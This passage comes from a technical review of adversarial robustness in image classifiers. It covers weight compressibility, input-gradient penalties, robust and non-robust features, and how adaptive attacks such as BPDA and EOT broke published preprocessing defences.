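*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) shows how concentrating a layer's weights in a few neurons or directions can increase sensitivity to perturbations in the worst direction. The paper calls such a layer compressible because the remaining neurons or directions can be pruned. Compressibility in this sense is a property of the weight matrix and differs from low mutual information.

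A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors, the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, along perpendicular directions. The largest is the greatest amplification that an L2 attacker can obtain from the layer. The overall size of the weights, called the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs and a Frobenius norm of 10:

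| Distribution of the singular values | Typical stretch of random noise | Greatest stretch of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all 100 directions | 1 | 1 |
| Equal in 4 directions, zero elsewhere | 1 | 5 |
| All in 1 direction | 1 | 10 |

Random noise affects these layers equally, but an attacker who aims at the dominant directions increases the effect by a factor of five or ten. This also happened in the earlier truncation example, where retraining put the same total weight on fewer components and restored the attack's full effect.

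The theorem of Barsbey and colleagues generalises this. Let the k largest singular values make up a share 1 − ε of their total, and let the smallest of those k be 1 − β times the largest. The top k then sum to at least k(1 − β)σ₁. For a matrix of width h, all the singular values together sum to at most √h times the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F. Combining the two gives

σ₁ ≤ [(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

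As k falls, the limit on σ₁ rises. A higher limit allows more sensitivity but does not prove that it occurs, and the bound can be loose, as in the table's middle row, where it is 25 and the true value is 5. A corresponding result for L∞ attacks depends on how much a few neurons dominate the layer. To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the bounds for its layers and correct for how well the sensitive directions of successive layers line up. Across small networks of varying rank, the resulting bound correlated at 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack.

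To test the mechanism directly, they trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, penalising the sum of the singular values while holding the Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew, the network became easier to compress and its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and moved the internal representation further.

Fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer showed the same decline on CIFAR-10, as did CLIP after fine-tuning with a penalty that favours few active neurons. The main attack was AutoPGD (APGD in AutoAttack), used at a quarter of the usual budgets on networks with ordinary training. The decline persisted in adversarially trained networks at full budgets.

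Concentrated networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool the network on many different images. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary perturbations but not to universal ones. This supports the explanation that concentration creates a few directions in which the network is vulnerable whatever the image.

Holding the overall weight size fixed isolates the effect of concentration, but a real penalty may also shrink the weights, which reduces sensitivity. Barsbey and colleagues report that these two effects opposed each other under one common penalty, and that the effect of concentration became the stronger one as the penalty grew. They also improved robustness after pruning by penalising differences in size among the largest 5% of a layer's filters, so that none stood out.

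Concentrating information in fewer components can therefore help an attacker unless something else limits how strongly those components respond. The 1/n experiments are consistent with this, since the penalty that improved robustness in the one-layer network also spread its variance more widely. No measurements yet show whether nested dropout or an information bottleneck concentrates the weights in a way that helps an attacker.

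### Penalising the input gradient

A penalty on the input gradient limits the response itself. To first order, an attack raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of that gradient, so a smaller gradient means a weaker attack. The version that Nassar and colleagues used as a comparison adds the average squared L2 norm over a batch:

cross-entropy + λ · average of ‖∇ₓL‖₂².

If each gradient entry in the earlier CIFAR-10 example has size 0.01, the gradient's L2 norm is 0.55, and an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.28. Halving every entry halves the rise in loss under both this attack and an L∞ attack. Training requires differentiating the gradient again, with respect to the weights, which takes more computation than ordinary training but requires no adversarial images.

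The formula also relates this penalty to adversarial training. The loss on an FGSM image is approximately L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so training on FGSM images resembles training with an L1 gradient penalty. Both methods rely on the gradient at the original image, so they remain vulnerable to PGD where the loss is curved.

A network can also reduce the loss gradient without becoming more robust. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w and a margin m in favour of the correct class, the gradient has length ‖w‖/(1 + eᵐ). With ‖w‖ = 1 and m = 2, this length is 0.119. Multiplying all the weights by 5 gives ‖w‖ = 5 and m = 10, and the length falls to 0.0002. In both cases, the attacker needs a change of length m/‖w‖ = 2 to reverse the prediction. This rescaling would lower the penalty on any image that the classifier already labels correctly by a wide margin. Tests of gradient penalties therefore need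 an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, such as the difference of logits ratio in AutoAttack.

Some penalties shape the gradient's direction or frequencies instead of its total size. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains each layer so that the gradient of the loss points along the layer's input. At the image x, the gradient is then g = c·x for some number c. Any change δ perpendicular to the image has g·δ = 0 and so no first-order effect, which rules out most directions of first-order attack. An attacker can still move along x, which scales the image's brightness. Alignment does not by itself shrink the gradient, so the best first-order attack of size ε still raises the loss by ε times the full dual norm of g. The remaining attacks may do less harm in practice, since scaling an image's brightness leaves its content intact.

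Fourier gradient regularisation penalises only the high-frequency part of the input gradient. A 2025 workshop paper, *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias*, motivates the method with *spectral bias*, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions first. It reports that the method more than doubles the robustness of a ResNet-18 under PGD on CIFAR-10, with almost the same clean accuracy. This gain is hard to judge without the starting accuracy, because networks with ordinary training often score close to zero under PGD at the usual budget. For example, doubling the 0.10% of the undefended VGG16 in the IB-RAR tests would give 0.20%. The reported result also comes from PGD, with no adaptive attack to rule out masking.

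To first order, the rise in loss is g·δ, a sum of contributions from each frequency, so removing the gradient at high frequencies makes the high-frequency part of the attack ineffective. A low-pass filter in front of the network has the same effect, because the gradient passes back through the filter and loses the same frequencies. In this sense, Fourier gradient regularisation is a softer filter that the network learns, and it can keep fine detail where using that detail lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty.

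An attacker can still use the low frequencies. If high frequencies account for three quarters of the gradient's squared L2 norm, removing them all only halves the norm and the first-order effect of an L2 attack. CIFAR-10 is also the favourable case, given the differences between datasets that Maiya and colleagues found, so the same penalty would probably remove less of the gradient that matters on larger photographs.

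## Why the gains are often small

Sorting, filtering and information penalties all limit which parts of the input a classifier can rely on. They make the classifier much more robust only if they remove the parts an attacker would use. In a simple model where every accuracy can be calculated, a sensible ranking of these parts keeps the ones the attacker needs.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

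The model comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. A hundred weak features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time. Averaging all hundred features leaves the mean at 0.3y but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so its accuracy is Φ(3) = 99.87%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

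If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6, subtracting 0.6y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.3y to −0.3y, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3) = 0.13%. The strong feature can move only from 1 to 0.4, so its sign doesn't change.

| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an L∞ change of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

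No classifier can combine near-perfect clean accuracy with high robust accuracy on this distribution. Suppose an input has label +1 and a correct strong feature, and an attacker shifts its weak features. It then looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Answering +1 is right for the attacked input but wrong for the clean one. The strong feature is correct 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general bound. In this example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution.

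### What PCA does with the model

The weak features all depend on the label, so any two have a covariance of 0.3² = 0.09. The direction that weights them equally, u = (sum of the weak features)/10, therefore has variance 1 + 100 × 0.09 = 10. The strong feature and every direction among the weak features perpendicular to u have variance 1.

PCA ranks the fragile direction, u, first. The strong feature is correlated with u, so the components mix the two slightly. The top component has variance 10.7 and 93% of its squared weight on u. The last of the 101 components has variance 0.25 and 93% of its squared weight on the strong feature. Truncation drops this last component first, and with it most of the only feature that survives the attack. A classifier that keeps only the top component has 99.9% accuracy on clean inputs and about 0.2% under attack.

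Ranking the components by predictive value does no better, because u has a correlation of 0.95 with the label, compared with 0.90 for the strong feature. An information bottleneck, which ignores distance, would also discard the strong feature if it could keep only one bit. It would keep the sign of the average, which carries 0.985 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.714 for the strong feature.

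The choice of coordinates matters as much as the ranking criterion. Ranking the original features by predictive value would work, since the strong feature has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, compared with 0.29 for each weak one. The same ranking fails after PCA because the rotation combines a hundred weak signals into one direction.

### Why the norm changes the ranking

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for what remains of a linear feature under attack. For a feature a·x, scaled to have variance 1, the worst-case correlation with the label is

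correlation − ε · ‖a‖* / sd(a·x),

where ‖a‖* is the dual norm and sd is the standard deviation before scaling. A wide spread protects a feature, while a large dual norm exposes it. In the model, a budget of 0.6 gives:

| Feature | Before the attack | Under L∞ | Under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One weak feature | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Average of the weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.76 |

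Under an L2 limit, the average is the most robust feature because the attacker has to divide the budget among a hundred features and can move each by only 0.06. Ranking by variance is then a good choice, and the failure of PCA in this model is specific to L∞ attacks. Sparse PCA addresses that weakness by keeping the L1 norm of each component small.

Real images show the same L2 pattern. Goh plotted the principal directions of CIFAR-10 for telling trucks from frogs, and found that the high-frequency ones were both less useful and less robust. A theoretical result by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, points the same way. For two classes with normal distributions, the best ordinary classifier weights each principal direction by the difference in means divided by the variance within a class, which makes it very sensitive along narrow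 directions. Training against L2 attacks inflates each variance σ² to

½σ² + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ depends on the budget. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weight on a direction of variance 1 falls by 16%, and the weight on a direction of variance 0.01 falls by 93%. Robust training here resembles a soft form of variance truncation.

The model gives a reason for caution about L∞ attacks, but it cannot predict results on a particular dataset. On MNIST, Al-Najjar and Megyeri found that PCA helped against L∞ attacks too. Digits have few of the faint, widespread signals that make the average so useful in the model.

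### Conditions for a large gain

A sorting or loading method produces a large gain only if:

- the fragile features are separable from the robust ones;
- the ranking or penalty finds the fragile ones;
- the classifier stays accurate without them.

The model is built to meet the separability requirement, and dropping the weak features lowers accuracy by about five points. PCA fails only because its ranking is wrong. Images are harder in each of these respects if they contain many features that predict the label but stop doing so when the image changes slightly.

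### Evidence that images contain such features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers rely on "non-robust" features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful when that average stays positive even if an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Non-robust features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so it does not discourage classifiers from using them.

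One experiment tested whether such features alone can support a classifier. The researchers changed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set would look like ordinary images with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animal photographs into nine classes.

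| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence that the network learned much from the small perturbations. When every cat is labelled "dog", a cat's visible features are always paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned only from them would do worse than chance on the test images. The network still reached 43.7%.

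The finding extends beyond everyday photographs to medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical datasets. Networks trained only on the perturbations reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue images (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%).

### Objections

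Goh questioned the random-label result in a separate comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), because an attack towards a random class may also add faint traces of that class's robust features. A linear model restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label images, so leakage explains part of the 63.3%. The same kind of model reached only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the images with fixed relabelling, so leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

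*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attack need not use predictive features. Its method searches for a change that fools one network while an ensemble of ten others still classifies the image correctly. Within the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Training on the relabelled images gave 2.5% accuracy on the real test set, compared with 23.7% for PGD images. These attacks exploit flaws in a single network, and another network can learn nothing useful from them.

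In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such flaws exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that repairing the flaws would leave the attacks that use predictive features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises a different objection, made in 2023, that non-robust features are useful only under supervised training. That would limit the claim about images in general, but sorting and loading methods mostly defend supervised classifiers.

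In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested how often attacks use each kind of weakness. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and checked whether an attack on the original changed the copies' outputs about as much as a real change of class would. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful small attacks barely affected the copies. When attacks could change the image by more than a certain amount, most did affect the copies, which suggests that these attacks altered predictive features.

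Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images. The network returned to the correct label in about 86% of cases when the attacks were built not to transfer to other networks, but ordinary PGD attacks kept their target label 95% of the time. Mild transformations may therefore defeat many attacks that exploit network-specific flaws while leaving attacks on predictive features intact. None of these attacks accounted for the transformations, so an adaptive attacker could do better.

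### Can a defender separate the fragile features?

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. The rebuilt image should contain only the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with substantial accuracy under attack, so the training data affect robustness. But this method needed a network that was already robust, whereas ranking features by frequency or variance is supposed to work without one.

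The separation is also incomplete. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 and measured 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their test with extra copies of the network indicated that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

The gains may be small partly because fragile and robust features depend on the same parts of an object. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that a network may respond to a small detail, such as a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can imitate faintly. They trained a classifier on fragile features alone and tested it on images rebuilt from the features of robust networks. It scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, but would have been expected to score at the chance level of 10% if the two kinds of feature were independent.

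Leakage could explain some of that, so they also used the fixed relabelling, which makes robust features misleading. The score fell to between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10, just above chance, but stayed at 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. The evidence for entanglement is therefore stronger on the larger images. This conclusion still depends on the rebuilt images containing only robust features, which a later result by Crawford and colleagues contradicts. Some of the score may come from fragile features that the rebuilding left behind.

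Some evidence points in the other direction. *Natural Jammers* describes work from 2021 that used an information bottleneck to separate a network's non-robust features and found that only some of them drove adversarial predictions. A penalty might then need to suppress only those features, but doing so still requires information about the network, which a fixed ranking of the input lacks.

### Can a ranking find them?

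Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, treats preprocessing and adversarial training as two ways of removing non-robust features, and notes that some of these features remain after low-pass filtering. As an extreme alternative, Smith proposes training on black-and-white edge drawings, which would sacrifice accuracy for robustness. Smith reports no measurements for this proposal, and a tiny change near an edge detector's threshold can still add or delete an edge.

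Two papers from August 2026 look at which features matter to an attacker. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) studies superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Elimadi scaled 30 features by 6 (the "robust" features) and the other 70 by 0.2 (the "non-robust" features), then compared ordinary training with training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs.

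The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity, where sparsity is the chance that a feature is zero. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels. Adversarial training clearly determined which features the representation carried here, without needing to rank them.

The toy experiment also meets every condition by design. Each feature has its own input coordinate, so separating them is trivial. The robust features have 900 times the variance of the others, so sorting by variance would find the same 70. Dropping the non-robust features adds very little to the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error. The attack has an L2 length of about 1, while a non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can overwrite any of them. There are no labels, and nothing corresponds to the hundred weak features whose average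 is the best predictor. The experiment supports the idea that robustness comes from dropping fragile features, but it does not show that variance identifies those features in images.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, looked for the sensitive directions of a trained MNIST network. Their method uses the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If z is the input to such a layer, ReLU adds a correction, ReLU(z) − z, to what would otherwise be a linear step. Carrying that correction backwards through the transposed weights of the earlier layers gives one direction in the space of images:

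ψₗ = W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ ⋯ Wₗᵀ (ReLU(zₗ) − zₗ).

The network has three ReLU layers, and rewriting its two pooling layers in the same form adds four more, for a total of seven directions out of 784.

AutoAttack succeeded against the network on 28.01% of the test images when the L2 norm of each perturbation could be up to 10% of the image's. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions reduced the success rate to 9.20%, whereas removing seven random directions left it at 25.42%. Much of the adversarial effect therefore depends on a very small subspace.

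Johnson and Rim undid two thirds of the attacks by subtracting seven directions from the perturbation, which a real defender cannot see. A defender would have to subtract them from the whole image, along with any image content in those directions. The directions also depend on the network's weights and on which units are active, so they change from image to image, and no single ordering of pixels, frequencies or principal components can list them. Johnson and Rim did not rerun the attack with the seven directions forbidden, which would have left an attacker 777 others. Adversarial images often lie just beyond the decision boundary, which may be why even random removals undid some attacks.

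The directions were more useful as a training penalty. Johnson and Rim calculated how each layer's correction affected the output and penalised effects that would change the predicted class. The table compares this method with 40-step adversarial training under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | L2, 10% of image length | L∞, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.48% | 71.47% | 25.00% |
| Penalty on sensitive directions | 99.53% | 88.47% | 70.05% |
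| Adversarial, 40 steps | 99.46% | 93.69% | 88.67% |

This is a substantial gain, and training takes about a ninth as long as with the 40-step method. Unlike a fixed ranking, the penalty adapts to each image and to the current weights. However, it describes the network accurately only near the original image, and it falls further behind adversarial training as the perturbation budget grows. All the results are on MNIST.

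### Does accuracy survive?

Losing fragile features reduces clean accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against L∞ attacks of different sizes. On MNIST, training against attacks of size 0.1 left clean accuracy unchanged at about 99.3%, and size 0.3 reduced it to 97.4%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.5% at 4/255 and to 79.6% at 8/255.

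In Mouton and colleagues' tests on medical images, adversarial training at 4/255 reduced accuracy on clean images from 88.55% to 76.08% for tissue and from 82.90% to 72.60% for retinal scans. Across the five datasets, the loss ranged from about 2 to 12 points. On most of the datasets, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate than standard ones after blurring, noise and similar corruption. On the retinal scans, accuracy under corruption rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. A hospital with inconsistent scanners might accept lower accuracy on clean images in return for that improvement.

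Adversarial training may also lower accuracy by making the learning task harder, so these losses do not measure the value of fragile features exactly. Even so, a filter that removed all such features would probably lower clean accuracy on data like these. A small reported loss in clean accuracy could therefore mean either that the dataset does not need its fragile features, as with digits, or that the filter left most of them in place.

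### When the gains can be real

The argument is weaker when the discarded components carry no information about the label. Suppose that a signal is sparse in a known basis, with ten coefficients that each have mean 0.5y and unit noise, and 1,000 others that are pure noise. A simple classifier weights each coefficient by its measured correlation with the label in 1,000 training examples. By chance, the noise coefficients get weights of about 0.03. Each of these weights is negligible, but their absolute values add up to 25, compared with 5 for the ten informative coefficients.

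| Coefficients used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an L∞ change of 0.2 to the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,010 | 91% | 3% |
| The ten that carry the signal | 94% | 83% |

The attacker in this example knows about the truncation. Keeping only ten coefficients also improves clean accuracy, because the others only added noise. The benefit is much smaller under an L2 limit, where the change needed to reverse a typical prediction rises by only 18%. The example depends on knowing in advance which coefficients matter. The wavelet front end of Marzi and colleagues, which withstood an attacker who knew about the defence on handwritten digits, is close to this ideal case.

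With more training data, the chance correlations shrink and so does the advantage of truncation. Sorting should therefore help most when there are few examples and outside knowledge of the signal is available, such as the physics of a sensor.

Pixels can also be ranked by their correlation with the label. Tsipras and colleagues did this for handwritten 5s and 7s, then trained an ordinary linear classifier on only the most correlated pixels. They reason that a pixel helps against an L∞ attack roughly when its correlation is at least ε, the same condition that identifies the strong feature in their model. With few enough pixels, the classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one. Both classifiers were linear, and the two digits differ clearly in where the ink falls.

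Regularisation can also bring a real gain where fragility comes from overfitting. Nakkiran constructed a dataset of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training early, after one pass through the data, produced a robust network. Robustness did not require discarding any predictive feature, so it did not reduce accuracy.

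Accuracy and robustness need not conflict, even when fragile features are predictive. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training produces one that is both perfectly accurate and robust. A sorting or loading method could also succeed there if its ranking or penalty favours the robust solution.

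## How these defences fare against attacks designed for them

Gradient masking can hide a network's fragile features from an attacker, so that a defence appears to have removed them. Preprocessing defences are prone to masking because rounding, sorting and random noise all disturb gradients. Evaluators design an attack for the particular defence to find out whether inputs that fool the classifier still exist.

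### How a defence loses its gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced gradient masking in published defences to non-differentiable steps, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode.

Rounding, which JPEG uses, is the simplest non-differentiable step, with a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Keeping only the largest coefficients of an image causes a subtler problem, because the derivative is correct while the same coefficients remain the largest but doesn't capture the jump in the output when one replaces another. Numerical errors can also make the computed gradient useless even where the gradient exists mathematically.

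With a random defence, the gradient from a single run may suit only that run.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence cleans an image by running a network many times, feeding each output into the next run. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the runs. Over 50 runs, a gradient that halves each time shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and one that doubles each time grows by the same factor.

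### How evaluators recover it

Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with non-differentiable steps. The attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's output, but uses a smooth approximation of the defence to compute the gradient. If a preprocessor g changes images only slightly, the approximation can be the identity function. The attacker then passes an image x through g, computes the classifier's gradient at g(x), and applies that gradient to x.

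Rounding shows why such a crude substitute can work. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, 1/7 apart, and an attacker moves every pixel by 8/255 (0.031) in the harmful direction. If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, about 22% of them cross a threshold and jump by 0.143, while the rest do not change. The average movement is 0.22 × 0.143 ≈ 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore barely weakens the attack on a linear classifier with thousands of inputs.

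For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over n random draws t₁, …, tₙ of the transformation:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws of the defence. Suppose every entry of the gradient has a true size of 0.01 but varies between draws, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. One draw then gives the right sign only 58% of the time, and an FGSM step achieves about 16% of its full effect. Averaging 10 draws raises the effect to 47%, and averaging 100 raises it to 95%. An evaluation with one or two draws can therefore make a random defence look much stronger than it is.

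The attacker can handle a long cleaning loop by using BPDA to skip the loop when computing the gradient, or by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack, which probably means that the longer attack got stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows more.
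- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget, although the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gives another sign of gradient masking, a large drop in accuracy between a reasonable one-step attack and a stronger one. This is weaker evidence, since a curved loss can also cause such a drop.

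A neural codec called Hyperprior shows several of these signs. When Räber and colleagues placed it in front of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 79.2% without an attack and 77.8% after 400 steps of white-box PGD at 16/255. Replacing the codec's gradient with random numbers gave similar results, so the real gradient was useless to the attacker. The researchers then trained a second network to imitate the codec and used its gradient through BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0.98% at a smaller budget of 4/255.

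Some CIFAR-10 results also show signs of unreliable evaluation. In the ablation by Stalder and colleagues, noise followed by a bilateral filter kept slightly more accuracy under ten-step APGD than under one-step FGSM, although the longer attack should have done at least as much damage. The same reversal appears for fast adversarial training, which adds no randomness at test time, so the ten-step attack may have been weak throughout. In the IB-RAR tests, an adaptive attack with 100 steps did less damage than one with 10.

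### The record since 2018

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. In an early case, Carlini and Wagner studied ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and found that an adaptive attacker could evade all of them. The table shows later re-evaluations of classifiers. The "before" column gives accuracy under the original evaluation's attack or under a standard attack that the re-evaluators ran.

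| Re-evaluated | Defence | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Strongest of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| 2018 | Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| 2020 | k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
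| 2020 | k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Max-Mahalanobis training loss | CIFAR-10 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% |
| 2022 | Barrage of Random Transforms | Imagenette | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| 2022 | Tuned random transformations | Imagenette | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| 2022 | Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 29.9% |
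| 2024 | Multi-resolution ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| 2024 | Multi-resolution ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The attacks had an L∞ budget of about 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and against random resizing, and 16/255 on Imagenette. Attacks on the five image transformations had a small L2 budget.

### 2018: obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR that claimed white-box robustness without a formal guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training.

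The five image transformations were cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, and two ways of rebuilding parts of the image, one of which replaced small patches with patches from clean images. The attack used EOT for the random cropping, BPDA with the identity function for JPEG and the reduced brightness levels, and both for the rebuilding methods.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding has no useful derivative, and the designers tested it with a weak attack. They trained one version on images from that attack and reported 80% accuracy against it. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced that version's accuracy to 67%, a warning sign that the designers' attack was weak. BPDA reduced it to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding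 gave about 50%. Adding the encoding made adversarial training less effective because the weak attack produced poor training examples.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable images before classification. Its designers thought that attacking the whole model was impractical because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish, but BPDA avoided both problems. Defense-GAN, a related defence, is meant to replace each image with the nearest one that its generator can produce. It still classified 55% of attacked MNIST digits correctly. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The practical version held up better only because it was imperfect at finding the nearest image.

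*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) separately concluded that much of the reported progress against white-box attackers was illusory, but accepted that there had been progress against black-box attackers.

### 2020: adaptive attacks that were not adaptive enough

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that adaptive attacks were almost absent from evaluations of new defences in 2017 but nearly universal by 2020. They tested 13 recent defences, most of which had already faced some adaptive attack, and brought the accuracy of every one well below the reported figure. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

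Two of the 13 defences rank components and keep only the largest. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest activations in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Changing an image by less than 0.1% could change which activations were kept and make the loss jump. Its designers intended these jumps to make gradients useless to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient at 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack reduced accuracy to zero, or to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version.

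The other defence keeps the largest coefficients of an image's discrete cosine transform, much like the sparsifying front end of Marzi and colleagues. It was meant to resist attacks that change only a few pixels, each by any amount. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed, but later work found that changing 25 can be enough to change which digit a person sees. The designers had tested only attacks computed on the network without the defence. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked through the transform, which is differentiable, they had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

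Marzi and colleagues' front end withstood an informed attacker on MNIST, but they assumed in their analysis that the attacker's changes were too small to alter which coefficients rank highest. A large change to a single pixel breaks that assumption. How well keeping the largest coefficients protects a classifier therefore depends heavily on the norm used to limit the attacker's changes.

The Max-Mahalanobis loss trains a network to place each class near a chosen centre in its feature space. An attack using the cross-entropy loss failed because one logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. An attack that directly targeted the centre of each wrong class reduced accuracy from 24% to under 0.5%. A penalty that reshapes a network's representation can likewise make an attack's loss function ineffective while leaving the network vulnerable to other attacks.

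Tramèr and colleagues also broke a generative classifier that samples random internal codes, as a variational bottleneck does. It combined four scores for each class, but only one mattered much. They attacked that score alone, averaging over 100 samples instead of the default 10, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifier's output varied so much that it mislabelled an unmodified image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

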